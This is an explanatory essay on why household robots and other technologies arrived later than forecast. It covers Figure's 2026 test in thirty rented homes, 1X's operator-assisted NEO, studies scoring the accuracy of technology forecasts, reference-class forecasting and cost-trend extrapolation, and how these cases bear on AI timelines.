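In the 1970s Quasar Industries, in New Jersey, advertised a home robot called Klatu that would clean, mow the lawn and walk the dog. It could do less than half of what the company advertised, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). AI researchers who watched Quasar's robot perform concluded that someone nearby was controlling it.

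The personal robots sold in the 1980s did almost no housework. Heathkit, which sold electronics in kits, released HERO 1 in 1982 for about $1,500 unassembled. It could roll around, detect light and sound, and speak, and buyers could add a small arm. Nolan Bushnell, the founder of Atari, started Androbot, which sold Topo, a robot controlled by radio from an Apple II computer. Androbot also promised a more advanced robot, BOB, that would fetch drinks, but never put it on the market. Hobbyists and schools learned a good deal about robotics from these machines.

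### Sales forecasts and a national goal

Forecasts of single-purpose machines were much more accurate. In *World Robotics 2004*, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe and the International Federation of Robotics counted about 607,000 household robots in use at the end of 2003, nearly all of them vacuum cleaners, and forecast 4.1 million by the end of 2007. By early 2008 iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba, had sold more than 2.5 million home robots. Other companies sold some too, so the forecast was probably only a little too high. The forecasters were extrapolating from existing sales of a product that already worked.

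South Korea's goal was vaguer because accounts of it gave different deadlines, all of which the country missed. In 2006 its Ministry of Information and Communication expected a robot in every household between 2015 and 2020, according to The New York Times' *In a Wired South Korea, Robots Will Feel Right at Home*. The manager of the ministry's robot project told the newspaper that his personal goal was 2010, and other accounts gave 2013.

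The ministry had in mind cheap robots connected to the country's fast broadband, not mechanical servants. The robots would pass on messages, teach children English, and sing and dance for them. Phones and smart speakers later did much of this without needing to move, just as the web made it unnecessary to book flights by talking to a machine. South Korean factories, meanwhile, came to use more than 1,000 robots for every 10,000 workers, the highest rate in the world. The country clearly had the money and the engineers, so a lack of either is a poor explanation for the missing household robots.

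### Gates's analogy with the personal computer

Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, cited the South Korean goal in *A Robot in Every Home*, a January 2007 Scientific American article. He argued that robotics was developing much as the computer business had thirty years earlier, and that robots could become a nearly ubiquitous part of daily life.

Gates compared the robotics industry of 2007 to the computer industry of the mid-1970s, when a few established companies sold expensive computers to businesses, hobbyists and start-ups built small machines, and there were few common standards. In his analogy, the robot arms in car factories corresponded to the old mainframes. His description was accurate, but it would have fitted robotics just as well in 1983, when Heathkit and Androbot were selling robots to computer hobbyists. No boom followed, which shows that an industry can stay at this stage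 for decades.

Gates also expected the parts to become cheap. Computing power had already become far cheaper, and the price of laser range finders had fallen from about $10,000 to $2,000 within a few years. He was right about sensors. In 2010 Microsoft began selling the Kinect, a video game camera that measures distance, for $150, and robot researchers quickly adopted it. Motors, gears and mechanical hands did not get cheaper nearly as fast.

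Gates thought programmers needed shared software so that they would not have to start from scratch with every new robot. Microsoft had just released a set of tools for this purpose. Gates was right about the need, but the common standard became ROS, a free system first developed largely at the robotics company Willow Garage, rather than Microsoft's tools. Microsoft closed its robotics group in 2014. ROS let researchers reuse each other's work, but there was still no general household robot.

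Another premise was that home robots would connect wirelessly to a PC that did the heavy computing. This was roughly right, though robot vacuums now connect to phones and remote servers instead of a desktop computer.

Gates's analogy also depends on an unstated premise, that robots would be able to do useful work once they had cheap parts and common software. Early personal computers could already do useful work. An Apple II added a column of figures correctly every time, and VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program released in 1979, gave businesses a reason to buy one. The program worked the same way on every Apple II. But a program for clearing a dining table has to handle a different table in every house, and its mistakes can break glasses. In 2007 nobody could write that program, so cheaper parts and better tools could not produce a household equivalent of VisiCalc.

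Gates acknowledged the difficulty, writing that a robot could have trouble telling an open door from a window. He also wrote that nobody could say when, or even if, the industry would take off. Because he gave no date, his forecast can't be scored. He expected most home robots to look nothing like people. An illustration in the article showed an office worker using her PC to check on her robots as they cleaned the floors, folded the laundry and cared for her bedridden mother. Of these, only the floor-cleaning robot has become a common product.

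### Why picking up a sock is harder than chess

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had described the underlying problem in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily, but that it was hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive things and move around. This is now called Moravec's paradox.

A chess program receives a complete description of its problem, including the position and legal moves of every piece, so it never has to recognise a bishop by sight. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, a person moved the pieces for it. A robot picking up a sock from a rug of the same colour must first distinguish the two, then find a place to grip the sock and reach it without knocking over a lamp. The sock changes shape as soon as the robot touches it. People do all this while thinking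 about something else, so they underestimate how much their brains are doing.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been improving at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and may seem hard mainly because people are not very good at it. This is a plausible account of human brains, but it doesn't explain how hard each task will be for a machine that learns in some other way. A second explanation is a shortage of data. The internet contains an enormous amount of text for programs to learn from, but hardly any record of what hands do and feel while folding a towel. If that is the main obstacle, companies could reduce it by collecting the data.

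Moravec knew about the paradox, but his forecast dates were still too early. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he expected that by 2010 robots as big as people, with minds roughly like a lizard's, would be able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He based his dates on growth in computing power. The founders of Dragon had done the same in 1993, but they already had a working method for speech recognition, while Moravec had none for household chores.

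Factories avoid much of the difficulty. Engineers bolt a robot arm to the floor, deliver the same part to the same spot every time and fence people out. Even humanoid robots in factories have had regular tasks. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that Figure 02, an earlier robot from the Californian company Figure, handled more than 90,000 components at a BMW plant. A living room changes constantly, as Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* points out. Furniture leaves only narrow paths, towels and pillows change shape, and the robot often has to walk and handle something at the same time. Each home is also different, which is why Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) called generalisation, not agility, the biggest challenge in robotics.

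### What the Roomba avoided

The Roomba went on sale in 2002 for about $200 and succeeded largely because it avoided these problems. The original model had no map and could not identify objects. It drove in spirals, followed walls, turned when it bumped into something and backed away from stairs.

This works because floors forgive mistakes. Suppose a robot wanders at random, and k is the total area it sweeps, counting repeats, divided by the area of the floor. The share it misses is then roughly

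missed share = e^(−k)

A robot vacuum that moves at random misses about 37 percent of the floor after sweeping an area equal to the whole floor, but only 5 percent after sweeping three times that area. It can clean some of what it missed the next day, and its owner can pull it out if it gets stuck under the sofa. A robot that washes dishes can make mistakes that repeating the work does not fix, such as breaking a plate.

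Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, writes that the company has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, but this success did not quickly lead to a general home robot. iRobot followed the Roomba with separate machines for washing floors and cleaning gutters. It added a camera to the Roomba for mapping rooms in 2015, thirteen years after the first model, and announced a robot lawnmower in 2019 but shelved it the next year. In 2025, 23 years after the first Roomba, its Chinese competitor Roborock took a step towards a more general robot when it began selling a vacuum cleaner with a small folding arm that could pick up socks.

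The money and experience gained from robot vacuum cleaners were less useful for developing other home robots than they seemed. Customers would pay for better suction, batteries and maps, which improved the vacuum cleaners but didn't help engineers build a robot that could hold a cup.

iRobot itself ended badly. Amazon agreed to buy it for about $1.7 billion in 2022, but European regulators objected and the companies called off the deal in January 2024. iRobot then laid off about a third of its staff. In December 2025 it filed for bankruptcy, under a plan that handed the company to Picea, its Chinese manufacturer. As with Dragon, the collapse is poor evidence of weak demand. People around the world bought about 20 million robot vacuums in 2024, more than the year before, but Chinese companies were selling an increasing share of them.

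### Ten steps in a row

A chore consists of many steps, and the robot usually has to get all of them right. If every step succeeds with probability p, and one failure does not make another more likely, the chance of completing n steps is

P(all succeed) = pⁿ

A robot that has a 95 percent chance of completing each step of a ten-step chore will fail at about four chores in ten, because its chance of completing all ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

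Figure has shown robots doing much longer chores. In January 2026 it released a four-minute film of a robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher in 61 separate actions, according to *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026).

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 61 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 4% |
| 99% | 90% | 54% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

One film does not show which row of the table applies. A company whose robot succeeds at 95 percent of the steps could still film a perfect run of the dishwasher task, but it would need about 23 attempts on average. At 99.9 percent, the first attempt would usually be perfect.

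The formula underestimates how often robots succeed when they can notice and correct their mistakes. A robot that drops a toy can often pick it up again. If the robot can retry each failed step once, with the same 95 percent chance of success, the success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75 percent, and the robot completes all ten steps about 98 percent of the time. Recovering from mistakes can therefore help more than making slightly fewer of them, but only if the robot detects the failure and has not broken anything.

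### Thirty rented homes

On September 17, 2026, Figure published a much better test than a film of one success. Its chief executive announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without any new training (Adcock, 2026). The robots were Figure 03 models, 173 centimetres tall and 61 kilograms in weight, running Helix 2.5 software.

According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, Figure's robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a living room into a basket, fold towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed, with the pillows in place and the duvet pulled up and flat. It got no credit for doing part of a chore, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

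爱范儿 reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, under blind scoring. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. It is probably larger, because each home had an average of 14 attempts in the same rooms.

Figure attributes the result to Index, its collection of data on human behaviour. More than 90,000 people contribute each week, adding 35 minutes of recorded activity every second, according to Fox. That comes to about 350,000 hours a week, or nearly four hours per person. When Figure trained the same model with the same data for the three chores but without Index, the model succeeded only 9 percent of the time (Fox reports 8 percent).

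A modest improvement at each step could produce this large difference, because the success rates of the steps multiply. If every attempt had consisted of putting away 14 toys, an overall success rate of 9 percent would mean a rate of about 84 percent for each toy, and 56 percent would mean about 96 percent.

Index might also have shown a smaller advantage in a comparison with the best alternative. The model without Index started from random numbers, whereas Figure's previous system, Helix 02, had started from a model already trained on images and text. A version of Helix 2.5 with that head start might have done better than 9 percent.

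Figure called the test "zero-shot", but only the homes and the objects were new to the robot. Figure had trained it on all three chores in other places, with a separately adapted version of the model for each. Its 237 successes in unfamiliar homes show that it did generalise from one home to another, though the test could not show whether it would manage a chore it had not practised. Those successes are hard to reconcile with rivals' claim that Helix 2.5 does not generalise at all, reported in 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

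This is progress on the problem that Gates's analogy left out. Helix 02 had needed data from the places where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched the success rate Helix 02 had achieved at a single site, with half as much data on the chore. But its 56 percent success rate is still well short of even 90 percent reliability, and a robot that attempted three chores a day at that rate would fail about nine times a week. It was also slow at some tasks. In one of Figure's films, it tidied a room in about 90 seconds but took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

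Fox reports that performance improved steadily as Figure added data, and the company has committed $3.5 billion to computing. Speech researchers also made steady gains by adding data, but the gains were small until the method changed. Figure's gains have been much larger so far, but a curve from a single study is a weak basis for predicting a date.

### A household robot with a human operator

The best-known humanoid for private buyers is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). A subscriber would pay the full price in about 40 months.

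There is no reliable public count of the NEO robots delivered to customers, which would exclude orders and test robots. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that 1X planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026. Robots from its new Californian factory were to go first to its own laboratory and internal home tests. In late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) said humanoids had finally come to people's flats, but described NEO as on sale and run by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

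How much the robot will rely on remote operation is just as uncertain. According to Notebookcheck, a 1X employee can control it at scheduled times for chores it cannot do alone, but the company had not said which functions would work without help at launch. Unlike Quasar, 1X openly discloses that a person may be operating the robot. Customers still have to accept that a stranger may see their home through its cameras.

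Unlike Waymo's remote staff, an operator who controls NEO through a whole chore has to work for as long as the chore takes. If operators cost $20 an hour, a figure assumed here for illustration, a $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 50 minutes of their time a day and leave nothing to cover the cost of the robot. 1X therefore needs NEO to do most chores by itself before it can sell the service cheaply to many people.

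Remote operation also gives a rough test of a robot's body, because a person does the seeing and planning. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO in 2025, an operator controlled everything it did, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Better software for seeing and planning would not have removed the whole delay, because the robot's hands, sense of touch and controls also slowed it down.

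Most humanoid robots now being sold go to places other than homes. Companies shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, and theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth, according to a Counterpoint Research count on HumanoidMegaHub. Shipments for the year so far exceeded 38,000, about one for every 500 robot vacuums bought in 2024.

### Brooks's dates for home robots

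Brooks's January 2018 list of forecasts included a robot that can get around almost any US home, despite steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

In mid-2026 he wrote that no laboratory had demonstrated this, and that the "homes" in humanoid videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around. He added that his product dates were "in real danger", presumably meaning that the products would come much later than 2030 and 2035.

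Figure's test, published a couple of months later, addresses part of Brooks's complaint. The robot worked in 30 real homes, and in some it had to squeeze around a bed. But the homes were rented for the test, Figure's staff arranged the objects, and the chores did not require the robot to climb stairs or work around a family. Brooks still seems to be right that nobody has shown a robot getting around almost any home, though his remark about film sets no longer applies to the best evidence.

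Brooks is also sceptical about robot hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) he argued that companies train robots mainly on video, while people rely on touch, with about 17,000 sensors in the skin of each hand. Figure 03's fingertips can detect a force of three grams, but a video of someone folding a towel does not record what the person felt. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of humanoids in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. A success rate of 56 percent at putting away toys and folding cloth does not refute this, because these chores need much less skill than buttoning a shirt. But "pathetic" has no agreed measure, so he may find the prediction hard to score.

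His forecast about safety is easier to check. He expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to be near people unless engineers find new kinds of mechanical systems, because a heavy machine that balances with powerful motors can hurt someone when it falls. 1X has tried to reduce the risk by making NEO soft and light. It weighs about 30 kilograms, half as much as Figure 03. If thousands of families live with such robots for several years, how often people are injured should show whether he is right.

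Brooks, like the companies, has a commercial interest here. His current company, Robust AI, makes mobile warehouse and factory robots that people can grab and redirect. He was nevertheless too hopeful about one part of home robotics. In 2018 he expected governments to fund the basic research needed for robots that help old people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed, and he now says this did not happen. He predicted that such a robot would arrive no earlier than 2028. By mid-2026 he had seen no robot that could do even one of these tasks repeatedly.

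People are most likely to argue over Brooks's prediction that an expensive home robot will go on sale no earlier than 2030. The robot only has to get around the home, not do the chores. If 1X or Figure sells a robot in 2029 that can climb the stairs and step over toys by itself, Brooks will have been too pessimistic, even if the robot still needs an operator to load the dishwasher.

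## How often technology forecasts come too early

People cite dictation, driverless cars and home robots because all three are famous for being late, so these examples cannot show how often technologies in general are late. Someone arguing the opposite could cite mobile phones and computers, whose success surprised even some of their inventors and promoters, according to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*. To measure how often forecasts come too early, researchers have to score a whole collection of them by the same rule, including forgotten ones.

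### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experienced scientists and engineers rate each forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 and 2 meant the innovation had happened, 3 meant it might still happen, and 4 and 5 meant the forecast was wrong or absurd. About 45 percent of the forecasts averaged 2 or better, which counted as a pass. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business, and their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

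Whether 45 percent is a bad score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that their book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future, but also that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes the second remark literally. He points to another list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which Kahn and Wiener would have accepted even bets, give or take a factor of five. That range includes odds of five to one, or a probability of 83 percent, so they must have thought the hundred innovations on the first list were even more likely. If he is right, they were extremely overconfident.

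About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication came true, but fewer than half did in the other fields. Albright suggests that computers and communication were easier to forecast because their capabilities had been rising and their costs falling for years.

All the misses on this list were either too early or simply wrong, but the list could hardly have produced any other kind. Kahn and Wiener forecast what would exist by 2000, so an innovation that arrived in 1975 counts as a success even if they had privately expected it in 1995. Innovations they never thought of are not counted as misses.

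An older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), found a similar success rate when it compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of new technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so doubting every new invention would not have made the forecasts more accurate.

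### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They took 81 statements about the year 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensors, communications and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

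The scoring rule explains part of this success. A statement was entirely true if anyone in the world had built and tested a working system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. One experimental vehicle was therefore enough to fulfill the forecast that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Most of the scientists rated that forecast entirely true, even though the Army had missed Congress's target of making a third of its new combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

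Kott and Perconti also left out statements that were too vague to score, and they acknowledge not counting technologies that arrived but that nobody had forecast. They had some interest in a high score, because they ran the Army's research laboratory and argued that such forecasts can guide research spending. Apart from a few statements that some weapon would *not* be available by 2020, the forecasts they scored, like Kahn and Wiener's, could be wrong only by being too early.

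### Errors in both directions

Researchers can tell that a forecast was too late only if it names the year of an event. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted such a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's horizon. An event forecast for ten years ahead could come up to three years early or late. Kott and Perconti report that, by this rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14 percent of those with longer horizons did.

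Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time an event would take as often as they underestimated it. This is the best evidence against the idea that technology forecasts usually come too early. It probably understates early errors, however, because a forecast's error can't be measured until the event happens. For example, a forecast of household robots for the 1980s has no final error yet. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, which they could not explain and which is surprising given the history of home robots.

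Forecasts based on numbers were best at predicting when an event would happen, while expert forecasts were best at predicting whether it would happen.

### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 forecasts, made since 1950, of when computers would match human thinking. Just over a third (34) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead. By 2012, 15 of the forecast dates had passed without human-level AI, and those forecasts had similar horizons to the rest. The known errors were all dates that were too early, but a date could be shown to be too late only once human-level AI existed.

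The paper became known for a separate, mistaken finding that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a forecast rested on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert, so Brooks and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but when Armstrong regrouped the forecasts, AI researchers and futurists still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

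### Scorings from 2025 and 2026

In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on earlier questions) made forecasts about AI, climate technology, weapons and disease. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored the first 38 questions and found that the same people had been too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about climate technology.

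| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of green hydrogen, 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 (million tonnes) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did |

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue.

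The olympiad result needs careful interpretation because forecasters were asked what year AI would win gold. If it had not won by 2025, the question would still be open and unscored. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann 2025) shows how this can make good forecasters look too cautious. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 20 percent chance of happening by 2036, and is exactly right. By 2026, ten have happened and the other ninety still might. Someone who scores only the settled questions sees ten events that all happened, though the forecaster gave each only a 20 percent chance.

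In real data from the forecasting site Metaculus, Lehmann found only 35 such questions among 2,018. For the same forecasts, including them raised the share of events that happened by 1.47 percentage points. The remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed. But the olympiad question is not the only evidence that the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI, because they also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI reached on three other tests.

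Forecasts with shorter horizons have missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people's forecasts of the state of AI about a year ahead. Most of these people expected very capable AI by 2040. Their median forecast was almost exact on two of five tests, too low on two and too high on one. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

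*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted progress too early. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measured progress in 2025 went at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about eighteen months. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the scenario. The State of AI Report, an annual review, made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, each for the following twelve months. By its own count, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong.

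These collections do not support a single correction, such as adding ten years to every date. Forecasts about information technology have been more accurate than forecasts about machines and materials, and in some of the largest recent errors about AI, the predicted dates were too late.

### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to expect their own projects to go faster than similar ones did, even when they know how long those took. In a 1994 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 56.

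If each of five independent stages has an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is only about 33 percent. Planners who think through a plan step by step naturally miss this, because each stage seems likely to go well and so the whole plan does too. Early finishes rarely make up for the delays, because the next team may not be ready to start.

Armstrong and Sotala cite the same study as evidence that people estimate much better when they are not involved in the project. The planning fallacy is therefore a plausible explanation for the dates Google's and Ford's managers gave for their own cars, but a poor one for the forecast of the 1964 RAND panel, whose members were not planning to build household robots themselves.

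Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which is progress through a lot of ordinary work, and insight. People can forecast grind fairly well. The Dragon founders' 1993 hardware projection succeeded because they mostly needed faster chips. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come, and Armstrong and Sotala point out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when a major problem will be solved. Someone who forecasts a technology by adding up the remaining work has to show that no insight is missing, and in 1999 Moravec could not have shown this for household chores.

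### Choosing a reference class

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy is reference-class forecasting. The forecaster finds a set of similar past projects, looks at how long they took, and starts from that range. The forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the new project, but only with good evidence. If a builder thinks a kitchen will take six weeks, but the builder's last ten kitchens took between eight and fourteen, the estimate should start from about eleven.

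This works well for kitchens because everyone agrees on what a kitchen is, but a new technology belongs to many classes at once. Suppose someone had asked in November 2007, just after the Urban Challenge, when the public would be able to ride in a driverless taxi. They could have based a forecast on any of several precedents.

| Precedent | How long it took | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| From one DARPA race to the next success | About 2 years | 2009 |
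| Connected speech, from IBM's laboratory to a general product | About 20 years | 2027 |
| Self-driving on motorways, from the German van of 1987 to a public service | Over 20 years, still unfinished | After 2027 |

The service near Phoenix opened in 2020, so the first answer was eleven years too early and the second seven years too late. Each class here has only one or two members, too few to give a proper range, but the choice of class would still matter if the classes were larger. Under Albright's figures, published in 2002, a forecast about computers would have had roughly an 80 percent chance of coming true and a forecast about transport less than 50 percent, and a driverless car belongs to both classes.

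People can easily choose the class that gives the answer they already believe. A forecaster can guard against this by listing the classes before looking at the dates and reporting the results for all of them. If the results range from 2009 to after 2027, an honest forecast should have a range nearly as wide.

### Early dates that bring in money

Some forecasts may have come too early because companies needed money, not because they misjudged the technology. General Motors told investors in 2017 to expect robotaxis in 2019, and Musk's dates for self-driving Teslas helped to sell cars. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a speaker believes the date, because company founders tend to be optimists.

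Forecasts can come too early even when the forecasters have no financial motive. The superforecasters of 2022 were not raising money for hydrogen plants, but they still expected hydrogen to be much cheaper than it turned out to be. If the managers who publicly gave 2021 as the date for driverless cars privately shared the doubts that Christiano heard in the industry, their dates were closer to promises than to forecasts.

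Early dates can also dominate when everyone is honest. Suppose five start-ups expect to need four, six, eight, ten and fifteen years, and investors back the one that says four. The public then hears the most optimistic forecast. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* describes a similar effect among AI forecasters, where optimists are more likely to enter the field and optimistic dates are more likely to get published.

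Even a forecasting contest that awards points for accuracy can reward early dates. If the question is whether something will happen by 2030, a forecaster who said "yes" can get points as soon as it happens, while one who said "no" has to wait until 2030. Forecasters who want points soon therefore have a reason to exaggerate the chance that it will happen. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) finds strong evidence of this in real forecasts, though the distortion seems to be slight. Most of those forecasts covered less than a year, and according to the paper, the effect should be larger over longer periods because the wait for points is longer.

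### Extrapolating with error bars

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecast a technology's cost without relying on anyone's opinion. They extend the past trend in its cost and calculate how far off the forecast is likely to be.

They work with the logarithm of the cost, because costs tend to fall by a percentage each year, and a constant percentage decline becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Each year the logarithm changes by a steady amount, the drift, plus a random amount, the noise:

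log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + noise

The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extends it τ years ahead. This can go wrong in two ways. The noise of future years accumulates. If σ is the standard deviation of one year's noise, τ independent years add a variance of σ²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it is an average of only m noisy changes. Its variance is σ²/m, and since the forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, the variance of the resulting error is σ²τ²/m. Together, leaving out a correction for not knowing σ exactly,

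error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

If σ is 0.1, costs typically stray about 10 percent from the trend in a year. With ten years of data, a forecast ten years ahead has a variance of 0.01 × (10 + 100/10) = 0.2 and a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45. This is an error in the logarithm of the cost, so it corresponds to multiplying or dividing the cost by e^0.45, or about 1.6.

| Years ahead | Variance from noise | Variance from the estimated drift | One standard deviation |
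|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Factor of 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | Factor of 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Factor of 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Factor of 2.2 |

If a part costs $100 today and the drift is −0.1 a year, its forecast cost in ten years is about $37, with a one-standard-deviation range of $24 to $58.

The same calculation gives a range for the date when the part will cost $37. The lower edge of the price range reaches $37 after 6.7 years and the upper edge after 16.7. The central forecast is ten years, but the part is as likely to reach that price about three years early as nearly seven years late. Even an unbiased forecaster who uses this method should therefore expect late surprises to be larger than early ones.

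Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. At each point in the past, they used only the data available then to forecast up to twenty years ahead, making more than 6,000 forecasts in all. The squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because years of fast and slow progress tend to come in runs. Allowing for this widens the factor in our ten-year example from 1.6 to about 1.8. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though they had much less data.

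Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no clear improvement, so the remaining 53 were not a random sample. One of those dropped was nuclear power, whose cost had risen. Someone forecasting in 1960 would not have known to leave it out. Experts did not foresee the rise, and for decades their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

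The formula also assumes that the drift stays the same, but trends sometimes break. The 53 histories include several breaks, so the wider error bars allow for breaks of the usual size, but not for unusually large ones. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, observes that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far too much progress in transport, materials and medicines, and too little in electronics.

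Finally, the method forecasts cost, or another regularly measured kind of performance, but not adoption. The price of dictation software fell from thousands of dollars to under a hundred, and most people still typed. Kay gives the example of fully automated shops, which engineers could build but customers did not want. The method also needs a past trend to extend. In 2007 a forecaster could have applied it to the price of laser range finders, but not to the price of a robot that clears the table, because nobody had sold one.

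## Whether these cases justify later dates for AI

Some people expect powerful AI later than most forecasters in the field do, and cite driverless cars as their reason. Dictation and home robots could serve the same argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Forecasts for these technologies were too early.
2. They were too early because computing advances in small steps and the last part of a task takes longest.
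3. AI will face the same delays, and current forecasts do not allow for them.
4. So the dates in those forecasts should be later.

### Three versions of the argument

Brooks gave the broadest version of this argument in August 2026, describing four speeds at which technology moves. A research idea, he said, takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype spreads much faster. Once engineers have a solid product, software typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of large-scale use. He thinks people see laboratories announce something new every six months and mistakenly expect businesses to change as quickly. One of his examples is the operating system Unix, which Bell Labs began in 1969. A free version called Linux followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012.

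Brooks has a good record with this method. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that someone had already written the key paper. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, fit both parts of the prediction. Brooks says, though, that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the big thing would be.

Brooks can choose when to start counting, which weakens his method. He traces language models back to the first mathematical neurons of 1943, which makes the research stage very long. If he had counted from the key paper of June 2017, it would have been about six years. Unix also had to compete with Windows, which already did what most people wanted. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake. He gave no figures on whether they were, so he didn't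 really answer the objection.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, has a version of this argument based on reliability. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had taken a perfect ride in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close. He now describes progress as a "march of nines", in which each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. Karpathy thinks serious software is similar, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. He expected AI agents to take about a decade. Willison (2025) emphasises in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy meant an agent that is something like an employee or intern.

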